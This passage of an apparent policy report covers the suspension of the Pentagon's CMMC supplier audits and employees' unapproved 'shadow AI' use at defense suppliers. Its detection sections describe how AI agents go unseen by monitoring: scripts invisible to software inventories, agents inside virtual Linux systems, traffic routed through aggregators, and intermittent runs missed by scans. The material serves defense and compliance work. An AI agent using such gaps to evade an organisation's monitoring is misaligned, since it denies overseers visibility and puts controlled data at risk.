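The machine shop with a score of 93 would therefore fail. It could postpone testing its incident response plan, which is worth one point, and use the exception for its unvalidated encryption. But it would have to fix its multifactor authentication, vulnerability scanning and log analysis before it could pass even conditionally.

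A few one-point requirements also cannot be put off, including the limit on using outside systems, so a shop that ignored that limit would fail. An assessor could ask how the shop stops staff from pasting a drawing note into a public website and test whether the office computers block it. The assessor would have no reason to ask about DeepSeek, since the ban on it is not one of the 110 requirements. The assessor would also be unlikely to learn what a machinist did on a personal phone last spring.

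### From the prime contract to the machine shop

The contracting officer enters the required level in a blank in the contract clause. Subcontractors must file their self-assessment results and affirmations of continuous compliance in the Pentagon's score database, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the final rule.

A subcontractor's required level depends on the information it receives and on the prime contract. A subcontractor that handles only federal contract information needs Level 1. One that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or an outside assessment if the prime contract requires one. Under a Level 3 prime contract, a subcontractor with ordinary CUI needs a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO.

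The drone drawing is defense-related CUI, so before the suspension the Pentagon could have required an outside assessment of the prime. If it had, the actuator maker and the machine shop would each have needed one too. A trucking firm that saw only the delivery schedule would have needed Level 1. The shop's IT provider would not have needed its own certificate, but the assessor would have examined its services as part of the shop's assessment. That review is an advantage over the flow-down clauses, which may not cover the provider's service agreement.

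A certificate also helps buyers. The actuator maker cannot look up the shop's score in the Pentagon's database, but it can ask to see a certificate from a firm that has no stake in the order.

### What the audits found

The public knows how many companies passed but almost nothing about what the assessors found. In its August letter to the Pentagon, the Cyber AB (2026) reported approximately 2,000 Level 2 certificates since early 2025 and cited them as evidence that the program works. The certificates show that about 2,000 companies could satisfy an outside assessor, which was not a safe assumption after DIBCAC's comparisons in 2022.

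Neither the Pentagon nor the Cyber AB appears to have published how many companies failed, so the pass rate behind the 2,000 certificates could be 95 percent or 50 percent. They also don't appear to have published which requirements companies fail most often in these assessments, so the best guide is still DIBCAC's 2022 list, which has validated encryption and multifactor authentication at the top. The Pentagon could probably work out both, because C3PAOs must upload their assessment results to one of its databases.

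Even a published pass rate would probably overstate how well prepared contractors are as a whole, because companies could choose when to be assessed and the best prepared probably went first. Some probably also paid for a practice assessment, as the Cyber AB did before DIBCAC assessed it. The Cyber AB concedes that even some of the cybersecurity firms that applied to become C3PAOs did not pass their own assessments.

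### Were there enough assessors?

In the 2024 rule creating the program, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. Assessors issued roughly 2,000 certificates in about 19 months, or 105 a month. At that pace, certifying the rest would take about 60 years, and each certificate expires after three years.

The pace was rising, though. GAO reported 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and the Cyber AB reported more than 1,100 in August 2026. If the number grew steadily from early 2025, it averaged about 633 over the 19 months, which works out at one certificate per assessor every six months. At that rate, 1,100 assessors would issue about 183 certificates a month, and certifying the remaining companies would still take 34 years.

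But the Pentagon's 2024 rule spread the first assessments over seven years, with about 500 in the first year, 2,600 in the second, 8,700 in the third and roughly 16,600 in each of the next three. That schedule calls for about 11,800 assessments by November 2028 and nearly 1,400 a month over the following three years. The table projects the supply of certificates under four assumptions.

| Assumption after August 2026 | Certificates per month at the end of 2028 | Total issued by then |
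|---|---|---|
| The 19-month average continues | 105 | 5,000 |
| The estimated August pace continues | 183 | 7,200 |
| The number of assessors keeps rising by 58 a month | 460 | 11,100 |
| The number of assessors keeps rising by 7 percent a month | 1,310 | 18,300 |

The increase from 633 to 1,100 assessors fits either steady growth of 58 a month or compound growth of 7 percent a month. At 58 a month, the program would nearly have kept to its plan through 2028 and then fallen far behind. Only compound growth would have come close to the pace the plan required from the fourth year, and few professions grow by 7 percent a month for long. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon that the program was on course to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which was possible but optimistic.

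The projections assume that assessors were working at full capacity, which may be wrong. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 366 teams. At 183 certificates a month, each team would finish one assessment every two months. Many assessors may have worked part-time or had too few clients ready for assessment. If so, the same assessors could have issued more certificates once contractors needed them.

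Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies announced the suspension, saying there were too few assessors for all the evaluations needed by November, according to the War Department (2026). The 2024 plan does not support this, since it called for about 217 certificates a month in the program's second year, not far above the estimated August pace. But demand was running ahead of the plan. Companies had already obtained about four times as many certificates as it projected for the entire first year. The announcement did not give the number of companies that Davies expected to need a certificate.

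Estimates of the shortage also confuse firms with people. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the Pentagon needs thousands of third-party assessors instead of around 100. But there were about 100 C3PAOs at the time, and these firms employ many more individual assessors. Still, renewing 76,600 certificates every three years would take about 12,800 people at the productivity estimated above, so "thousands" is a fair description of the eventual need.

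The Pentagon could have eased the shortage without giving up the audits. The Cyber AB proposed a minimum of two assessors per team instead of three, which would allow 50% more teams. It also objected to the government background investigation that every assessor must pass. The investigation takes several months, and contractors' own employees handle CUI every day without one.

### The price of an audit and the price of compliance

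The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment and affirmation, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm. The rest would cover the company's time and help with preparing documents and taking part in the assessment. The Small Business Administration estimates that total compliance costs can reach about $594,000.

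| Cost to a small company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee to the C3PAO | $31,000 |
| Preparation, documents and staff time | $71,000 |
| Security systems, licenses, staff and other costs | Up to $492,000 |
| Total | Up to $594,000 |

The third amount is rough because it is the SBA's upper figure minus the Pentagon's estimate for a typical small company. It includes costs such as new log-in tools, encryption, a separate network for CUI, cloud hosting and monitoring. On these figures, the assessor's fee is about 5 percent of the largest bill.

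The 7012 clause already required the security work, so supporters of the audits can argue that a company facing a $594,000 bill had promised for years to do work it had not done. Suspending the audits saves such a company at most $102,000, unless it also leaves the security work undone.

That reply is right about the law, but the cost may still drive small suppliers away. When nobody checks a rule, many companies comply with only the cheapest parts of it, and an audit makes them pay for the rest. A 40-person shop with $500,000 a year in defense sales and a 10 percent profit margin earns $50,000 a year on that work. The assessment alone, at $34,000 a year over three years, would take about two-thirds of that profit. The owner might reasonably give up defense orders, whichever rule is to blame for the cost.

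Not every company can pass the cost on. In March 2025, Pentagon official Stacy Bostjanick said that contractors would charge the government for compliance and that program budgets needed to rise to cover this, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). That works best for a prime contractor whose contract reimburses its costs. A machine shop that sells housings at a fixed price has to raise its next quote and hope its competitors do the same. A newcomer must pay for everything before winning its first order. The Pentagon declined industry's request to state that it would reimburse reassessment and recertification.

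The Cyber AB argues that small firms can meet the requirements, since about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses and have done so. The comparison is weak because C3PAOs employ security specialists and don't have milling machines running software from 2005. The Cyber AB's own experience is more useful. Its largest challenges included paying for an outside IT provider and government-grade cloud licenses, and writing a large set of documents. It found much of the required paperwork disproportionate to its security value, and the Pentagon's critics of the program make a similar complaint.

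The Cyber AB lists only two likely ways to cut these costs significantly, either a secure online workspace run by the government or a prime, or grants or tax credits. It made no specific recommendation because the subject is outside its expertise. The Pentagon has piloted such a workspace on a small scale. GAO found 75 participants in the pilot, called Valion Cloud, in July 2025.

### Level 2 for suppliers that did not need it

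The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. But according to CSIS, primes and government solicitations increasingly required Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not involve CUI. Some program offices also began requiring outside assessments in 2026, before the second phase was due to start.

Primes sensibly wanted suppliers to have Level 2 already, because they might later need to send a supplier a controlled drawing, and one with Level 2 could receive it without delay. Suppliers bore most of the cost. For a company that never handles CUI, the SBA's $594,000 could be an entirely new expense, because the 7012 clause had not required it to meet the 110 requirements.

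Buyers passed on CMMC too widely because a certificate is easy to ask for and protects them. The earlier product bans suggest the opposite problem, since buyers may forget to pass on a clause that brings them no benefit and that they cannot check. A buyer that asked every supplier for proof about its AI tools could repeat the CMMC problem, and a shop that makes unmarked brackets might have to give up software that no government rule forbids.

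### GAO's warning

GAO's March report found that the Pentagon's plans covered six of the seven elements of a good strategy and only partly covered the seventh, which is outside factors that could derail the program. GAO identified three: too few private assessors, small businesses leaving because of the cost, and changes in the security standard. NIST issued Revision 3 of the 110 requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses Revision 2. GAO did not recommend weakening the program.

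Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not planned for these factors because they could not control them, and that they expected to waive assessments if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers would undermine the program's purpose of verifying compliance. The Pentagon also advised against waivers, in its own memo, for work that only contractors with security clearances may do, so subcontractors on that work would have needed certificates even if no assessor was free.

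The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for outside factors. Four months later, it cited two of the three as reasons to stop.

### The July suspension

Davies and Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, announced the suspension on July 13, 2026. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that Davies's memo called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industrial base quickly. Duffey said that the rules locked out start-ups and small manufacturers and that the pause would keep companies from having to leave defense work.

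According to MeriTalk's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the official statement attributed this to recent data, including SBA reports. But the Pentagon's announcement did not include the number of companies that had left or planned to leave. The SBA's cost figure makes departures plausible, though most of that cost comes from requirements the Pentagon kept.

Officials had other complaints. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's blog post, relays five reasons that the chief information officer's staff gave for the pause, including unclear definitions of CUI, outdated standards and too much emphasis on compliance. These are fair criticisms of the requirements and of how the Pentagon marks its documents, but they apply equally to a self-assessment, in which the owner has to interpret the same unclear definitions alone.

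Contracting officers had to remove requirements for C3PAO and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable," according to *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. For existing contracts, they had until the next option or scheduled administrative change. Two machine shops doing similar work could therefore have had different obligations for months.

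The order bound contracting officers, not private buyers, so a prime contractor can still require its suppliers to have certificates as a condition of its purchase orders.

### What stayed in force

Most of the rules stayed in force during the suspension. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that the 7012 clause, Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, the cloud security rule and the duty to report incidents still applied. Contractors still had to file scores, and the government could still conduct some assessments itself, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Program managers could still require Level 1 or a Level 2 self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

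The passing rule for a Level 2 self-assessment is the same as for an outside one. The machine shop with a score of 93 still does not qualify, even conditionally, but its owner now decides whether the log analysis counts as done. The owner also signs the yearly affirmation. Self-assessment may increase the risk of a False Claims Act case, as the title of Ramish and Prince's article suggests, because the company can no longer point to an independent assessor who agreed with it.

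On September 3, the Pentagon put the suspension into its purchasing rules. In a memo, John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, told contracting officers to use the rewritten purchasing rules instead of the 2025 CMMC contract rule and to remove every third-party assessment requirement. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* argues that this makes the pause harder to reverse. That seems overstated, because the memo is a class deviation and the Pentagon can replace one deviation with another, as it has repeatedly done with its information-security rules since December 2025. The regulation that created CMMC's levels and assessments remains in place, and permanent changes to it would require formal rulemaking.

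### The case for outside verification

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC's early development, opposed any loosening of the standard and argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this was the wrong time for it. She was defending her own program, but she also knew why the Pentagon had started it.

The Cyber AB argued that private certification is the Pentagon's only workable option. In its view, the Pentagon cannot stop buying from industry or let suppliers neglect CUI, so it must rely on self-assessment, government inspection or private certification. The Cyber AB said self-assessment has already failed and the Pentagon cannot build an inspection force large enough for tens of thousands of companies.

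The evidence on inflated scores supports the first step. The second is also reasonable if every company needs an inspection, but the Pentagon could inspect a small random sample and leave the rest unsure whether they would be next. The argument also doesn't address Davies's point that a certificate describes one moment in a three-year period. The Cyber AB accepts part of this criticism. A certified company that significantly changes its network must pay for another full assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The Cyber AB suggests letting assessors check only the change and crediting companies that monitor their systems continuously.

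AI would create a similar problem. The machine shop might have to pay for a new assessment if it added an approved AI assistant to the system that holds its drawings, but a machinist could use a free chatbot on a phone without triggering a review.

### What the task force concluded

The Pentagon gave a CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days, until September 11, to review the program. It also asked industry for comments. The questions to industry covered ways of "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities," according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

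Davies said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). The responses ran to more than 10,000 pages, and over half of the respondents supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many also complained that the Pentagon marks CUI inconsistently.

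The responses are weaker support for the pause than they seem, because companies that objected to CMMC had the most reason to write in and many respondents were not contractors. Internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses, only 509 of them from the defense industry, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, an October 30 post that draws on Federal News Network's reporting.

The summaries only partly support the official explanation. Respondents often cited the burdens of software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information to protect. Most of these burdens come from the 110 requirements, which the Pentagon did not suspend. Some respondents also cited the price of outside assessments. Federal News Network concluded that the feedback undercut the Pentagon's reasons for the pause. However, the comments support the officials' broader complaint that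 small companies find the whole system expensive and confusing.

The task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Some would clarify the existing rules, with more consistent guidance for assessors, better CUI markings and a clearer explanation of which systems need protection. Others would take longer, such as accepting work companies have done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for closing gaps and moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form.

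By October 30 the Pentagon had neither approved any of these options nor set a new date, and it does not appear to have done either since. A narrower restart would presumably apply to fewer companies, which would ease the shortage of assessors, but it could exclude the machine shop because the shop is small. The Cyber AB warned that assessment firms would not survive another long wait for rulemaking unless existing certificates kept their value and new assessments could continue. The Pentagon stopped the audits because it had too few assessors, and it will have even fewer when it restarts them if those firms close.

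## How common is shadow AI, and can a supplier detect it?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge. In the largest academic survey, nearly half of the employees who use AI at work admitted using it in ways that break their employer's rules. Nobody appears to have measured the rate among defense suppliers. A 40-person machine shop can find a good deal of shadow AI on its own computers, but neither its owner nor an outside assessor is likely to learn what a machinist typed into a personal phone.

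### How unapproved AI gets in

| Way in | Example at the machine shop | What leaves | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account | A machinist types a drawing note into a phone | Whatever the user types, photographs or uploads | The chatbot vendor, on consumer terms |
| AI feature inside approved software | An estimator clicks "summarize" in a PDF reader | Often the whole document | The software maker's cloud, or an AI company it uses |
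| Meeting transcriber | A customer's note-taking bot joins a video call | Everything anyone says, and sometimes the shared screen | The transcription company, then the inbox of everyone who gets the summary |
| Coding agent | A programmer has an agent repair a script for the milling machine | The files the agent opens and the results of its commands | A model provider, sometimes through a reseller |
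| Model on a local machine | An engineer runs a downloaded model on a laptop | Normally nothing | It stays on the laptop |
| The IT provider | A technician pastes a server log into a chatbot to diagnose a fault | User names, network details and perhaps passwords | Whichever AI vendor the technician uses |

Employees can use personal AI accounts without going through their employer's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Home Depot associate who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. If his phone uses mobile data, the store's network has no record of those questions, whether or not Home Depot approves of this use.

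Employees have a harder time recognizing AI features inside ordinary software. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* warns that government workers may not realize that a grammar checker or report editor can expose sensitive data to an unvetted outside service. An update can add such a feature to a program the shop approved years ago, so an estimator who uses it has good reason to think it is allowed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about critical infrastructure, lists embedded features, along with consumer tools and personal accounts, as ways of using AI that leave companies with less visibility and control.

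Meeting transcription bots and IT providers bring in AI that the shop did not choose. The shop can set rules for its own staff, but it has no control over a bot that the actuator maker's engineer brings to a call. It may not know which tools its IT provider's technicians use.

Coding agents can send out much more than the user types. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line. The agent runs with the user's permissions, so if a programmer's account can open the folder of controlled drawings, the agent can too. Its traffic may also go to an aggregator, a company that resells many developers' models through one connection. An employee could then use a DeepSeek model while the shop's network logs show only the aggregator's name.

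Agents also write scripts and set up automations, which may themselves be unapproved. In Canale and Soulis's model, if each employee adopts κ unapproved tools a month and the company removes a share δ of them, the stock settles at κ/δ tools per employee. Agents raise the rate at which employees create tools, and some of those tools create more. If a share φ of the tools can do this, each at a rate σ, the stock grows without limit whenever σφ is greater than δ. In one illustrative case, a company that retires 15 percent of these tools every month still ends up with ten per employee. A single clean-up would not last in this model because new tools keep appearing. Nobody has measured σ, so the model does not show that any real company is past the threshold for unlimited growth.

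A local model sends no data out, so a drawing note typed into it stays on the laptop. But the ban on DeepSeek's models can still apply.

### What employees admit

The best academic evidence is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne in partnership with KPMG, which sells AI consulting. It surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. Employees who use AI answered the question "At your work, how often have you…" for each behavior on a list.

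| Behavior | Ever | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |
| Used AI tools without knowing whether it is allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Avoided revealing the use of AI | 61% | 42% |

The first column includes people who answered "rarely," so a single upload is enough to count. The figures leave out the 27 percent of employees who never use AI at work. If everyone else was asked the question, about 35 percent of all employees had uploaded company information at least once. The survey's examples of such information were financial, sales and customer data, which would rarely be CUI.

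More people had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed than had knowingly broken a policy. Nineteen percent of employees did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. Much shadow AI may therefore come from confusion about the rules.

The American results were similar. According to Quartz, 46 percent of US workers in the study had uploaded sensitive company information and intellectual property to public AI platforms. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers suspected that people underreported their misconduct.

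Gallup's figures are more recent and cover only the United States. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of workers used AI in their jobs and 47 percent said their employer had integrated AI tools. At least 5 percent of workers therefore used AI at an employer that had not, as far as they knew, integrated it. The share is probably higher, since not everyone uses the tools an employer provides. Gallup found a similar gap in 2025 and suggested that some employees were using personal AI tools, HR Dive reported. The gap is only a rough guide to shadow AI, because an employer can permit AI without integrating it, and one in five workers did not know whether their employer had done so.

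No federal agency appears to have published a survey of unapproved AI use among contractors' staff.

### What companies find on their machines

Monitoring computers and network traffic doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but the companies that publish the results usually sell monitoring tools. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's data from nearly 10,000 software developers' machines. About 51 percent of the machines had at least one MCP server, a program that lets an AI agent use outside tools or data, and 43 percent of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Some of the servers were missing from the companies' central inventories. The same vendor estimated from its customers' data that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organizations. Developers adopt AI tools earlier than most workers, so these figures are a poor guide to AI use in a machine shop.

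*From Frontier to Shadow AI* summarizes other industry findings that unapproved AI applications often stay in company systems for long periods. No study appears to have used traffic data from a sample of small manufacturers to count how many computers contacted a public chatbot. Such a study would be useful, though it would miss phones on mobile networks.

### What vendors' surveys add

Vendor surveys tend to report higher figures. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) covered a BlackFog survey that ITPro also cites. MarketingProfs summarized a Cybernews survey, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported one apparently by PagerDuty. Kiteworks' *Data Security & Compliance Risk* (2026) asked about organizations instead of individual employees.

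| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog, a data-security company | 2,000 UK and US employees | Had used AI tools at work without approval | 49% |
| Cybernews, a security news site | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Use AI tools for work that the employer has not approved | 59% |
| Apparently PagerDuty, a software company | Office workers | Secretly use banned AI tools | 66% |
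| Kiteworks, a seller of compliance software | Organizations | Found employees using unapproved AI with company data in the past 12 months | 65% |

These percentages measure different things. A tool may be unapproved because nobody has considered it, not because it is banned. The Kiteworks figure counts an organization with one offender the same as one with a thousand. The sponsors of the first and last surveys also gain customers when managers worry about data leaks.

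In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent said that their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it, and executives and senior managers were the most likely users. BlackFog surveyed people at companies with more than 500 staff, and 69 percent of the top executives among them put speed ahead of security, according to TechIntelPro. In a 40-person shop, the owner who signs a statement about AI may be the person using the chatbot, and would then have actual knowledge that the statement was false.

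Among organizations that told Kiteworks they had detected unapproved AI use, 36 percent found that the tools had received customer data and 33 percent found that they had received IT credentials, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Kiteworks noted that the 35 percent of organizations that found nothing may lack the means to look.

### The gap in the defense figures

Only 17 percent of 104 organizations seeking CMMC certification had a formal AI governance framework in 2025, according to the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, which was reporting on another Kiteworks survey. This is the nearest defense-specific figure, but it measures company rules rather than employees' AI use. A company without a framework may still forbid chatbots, and machinists may use them even where a framework exists.

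Neither of the two large contractor surveys of 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, lists AI use among its topics. The sample in Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026) would also have been a poor guide to small suppliers. Of its 273 companies, 56 percent had at least 1,000 employees and only 5 percent had between 50 and 249, the smallest size category in the report. Forty-five percent were in information technology and cloud services.

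General figures could overstate AI use in a machine shop. Gallup found that AI use is least common in production and service work. At the end of 2025, 40 percent of finance employees used it frequently, compared with 19 percent in retail. Machinists spend less of the day writing than accountants, and defense workers have had more warnings about where they may send drawings.

They could also understate it. The Melbourne fieldwork ended in January 2025, and AI use has grown since. A small shop is less likely than a large company to offer an approved tool or manage its computers closely. Employees who handle controlled drawings also have more to lose by admitting a mistake, even anonymously. On balance, unapproved AI use is probably less common among a shop's staff than among office workers, but the shop is less likely to know about it.

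The truth of a yes-or-no statement depends on whether anyone has used the tool. Suppose each employee has the same, independent chance of having used it.

| Chance that a given employee has used unapproved AI for work | Chance that at least one of 40 has | Chance that at least one of 10 has |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 18% |
| 5% | 87% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 65% |

The last column might describe the ten people who see the drawings. Employees copy one another, so AI use will cluster in some shops and be absent from others. This makes these chances somewhat too high. Even so, a shop with a rate far below any in the surveys would often have to answer "yes."

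### Documented cases

The best-known government case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who used ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports that the agency blocked the chatbot but had given him a temporary exception. ITPro reported that he uploaded sensitive documents to the public version, with no serious consequences. Because of the exception, this was not shadow AI in the strict sense, but it shows that permission to use a tool does not settle which documents may go into it.

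Canale and Soulis recount the standard corporate example, Samsung, which banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. They also cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that one in five breached organizations had a breach involving shadow AI. The study covered only breached organizations, so this figure does not apply to companies in general.

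No public case appears to involve a defense supplier's employee putting CUI into a chatbot. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because contractors report incidents to the Pentagon privately and can report only the ones they discover.

### What each detection method can see

NIST SP 800-171 does not mention generative AI by name (Bonnie, 2026, *AI Governance for CMMC Level 2*), but several of its requirements call for the records that a company would use to find AI tools. These requirements apply to systems that hold or protect CUI, so a shop that keeps its drawings on a separate network need not apply them to the front-office laptops. The costs in the table are rough because they depend on what the shop's IT provider already runs.

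| Method | Likely burden on a 40-person shop | Closest requirements in Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Low if the provider already manages the computers | 3.4.1, keep an inventory of systems, including software; 3.4.9, control and monitor software that users install |
| Web and network logs | Moderate: a filtering service, plus someone to read the results | 3.13.1, monitor communications at the system's boundary; 3.14.7, identify unauthorized use |
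| Data-loss tools | High: licenses, setup and frequent adjustment | 3.1.3, control the flow of CUI, though no requirement names such a tool |
| Browser and device controls | Moderate on company computers; hard to impose on personal phones | 3.1.20, control the use of external systems; 3.1.18, control connections by mobile devices |
| Billing records | A few hours a year | None |
| Staff survey | About seven hours of staff time, at ten minutes each | None; 3.2.1 requires making users aware of security risks |

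A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer, so it can find the ChatGPT desktop app, a coding agent or a program for running local models. It misses a chatbot in a browser tab, because nobody installed anything, and it may record an approved PDF reader without showing that its maker has added an AI feature. It also misses an agent that exists only as a short script. Canale and Soulis ran one written in a few lines of Python, and the only software the computer could identify was Python.

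The most obvious way to find browser chatbots is through web logs. A filtering service records which sites each computer contacts and compares them with a catalog. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, but the service cannot discover an application that is missing from it. The log would show that an office computer had contacted DeepSeek's website, but usually not what the employee typed, because the connection is encrypted. It also would not show that an employee had reached a DeepSeek model through an aggregator or run one on a laptop. A laptop used at home may bypass the shop's network.

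A log is also useless if nobody reads it. The hypothetical shop that scored 93 in its self-assessment recorded log-ins that nobody looked at, and its web records could easily go unread too.

Data-loss tools inspect what leaves a computer and might stop an employee from uploading a file with a CUI marking or a message containing a known part number. They are much less likely to catch a retyped note, because a bore diameter or coating specification looks like ordinary numbers. Even among the organizations Kiteworks surveyed, only 27 percent had a data-loss tool designed for AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch.

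Browser and device controls can block chatbot sites, stop employees from adding AI extensions, switch off some built-in features and record attempts to get around the blocks. An employer can impose these controls on a company laptop without asking, but needs the owner's consent to put them on a personal phone. Employees may reasonably refuse to let their employer manage a phone that also holds family photographs.

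Billing records can reveal a subscription on a company card or a new AI charge on a software invoice, but they are a poor way to find the most common tools. In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of employees who use AI at work used free public tools and 18 percent used public tools they paid for themselves, neither of which would appear in the shop's accounts.

A staff survey is the only method on the list that can find AI use on personal phones. Staff may not answer truthfully, though, since 61 percent of the AI users in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing their use. People are more likely to admit it anonymously, but the owner can learn from an anonymous answer only that a drawing note went to a chatbot, not who sent it or which drawing it came from. The owner would then have to investigate, and learning of the incident may have started the 72-hour deadline for reporting it.

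The inventory, the data-loss tool and the controls on company computers would not detect the coating note that the machinist typed into a free chatbot on a phone, and there would be no bill to reveal it. If the phone was on the shop's Wi-Fi, the web log might record the site's name. Otherwise the owner would have to learn about it from the machinist or someone who saw it.

The same gap makes the IT provider hard to check, because its technicians work on their own computers and the shop does not have the logs.

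### An experiment in finding agents

Canale and Soulis tested whether a company could detect AI agents from their behavior, without a list of known products. A simple rule flagging any program that holds an encrypted internet connection and runs commands would also flag ordinary software, for example when it downloads and installs an update. They therefore built "behavioral twins," pairs of programs that act identically except that only one contacts an AI service. No rule based only on the behavior the twins share can tell them apart.

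Agent Detector also checks which service a program contacts, using a catalog of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. Its developers tested it on one Windows workstation against 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times. Two behavioral rules flagged every harmless twin of an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these twins and found every agent in most runs.

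The test was small and used artificial agents, so it does not give a detection rate for a real company. A single scan caught an intermittent agent about a third of the time. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching an agent that ran on and off all day, eight scans would catch it about 96 percent of the time. A script that ran once for ten seconds would probably escape detection. The tool also misses agents inside a virtual Linux system on the same computer, and it deliberately ignores browsers, leaving those to web filters.

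Agent Detector is free, and each scan takes about 154 milliseconds, so it would barely affect the shop's computers. The shop would still need someone to install it through Microsoft's device-management service, keep the catalog current and read the findings. Canale and Soulis admit that an earlier version of their catalog had fallen behind Anthropic's published network addresses. CyberSheath's contractors already spend an average of $155,204 a year on cybersecurity, about three times the defense profit of the hypothetical machine shop with $500,000 in sales.

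The tool shows the user of an unapproved agent a notice and records their acknowledgment instead of blocking the agent. Canale and Soulis chose this design because they think blocking without visibility pushes people toward channels the company cannot see.

### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

In the Melbourne study, 67 percent of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI reported conduct such as uploading company information to public tools or breaking AI policies, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use, 33 percent where there was no policy and 38 percent among those unsure whether there was one. The study concluded that outright bans may be ineffective. Nicole Gillespie, who led it, put it more strongly to HR Grapevine (2025), saying that "if employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing."

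The comparison does not establish this, because employees cannot break a policy that does not exist, so workplaces without one will always look better on part of the measure. The percentages also cover only people who use AI. If a ban persuaded most employees to stop, the few who continued would nearly all be rule-breakers.

Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. The first has a policy guiding AI use, and 73 employees use AI, of whom 56 percent, or 41 people, misuse it. The second has a ban that has cut the number of users to 30, of whom 67 percent, or 20 people, misuse it. The second company has a higher rate of misuse among users but about half as many people misusing AI. The figure of 30 is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the survey's percentages. Employers may also ban AI because they have already found employees misusing it.

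The same study has some evidence that bans deter people. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14 percent said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4 percent of all employees, which is sizeable given that only 6 percent said their employer had banned generative AI. Some of the 4 percent probably worked at companies that had not approved a tool but had not banned AI either.

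Bans do not stop everyone. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers disallowed generative AI. Some admitted using it secretly, and one participant who sometimes supervises other employees had "turned a blind eye" to it. AI made up for software that was hard for these workers to use, so they had a much stronger reason to disobey than a machinist who would save a few minutes on a coating question.

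Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibiting AI leaves nearly as much risk as before. That result depends on an assumption about how much AI use people hide, so it isn't evidence of how much they actually hide.

### Does an approved tool help?

An approved tool should help reduce shadow AI because much unapproved use seems to be a matter of convenience. Thomson Reuters explains that government approval of new software is often slow, while free tools are available immediately. In the BlackFog survey, 63 percent of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed, according to TechIntelPro. An approved option would remove that excuse, but employees who gave it might keep using unapproved tools anyway.

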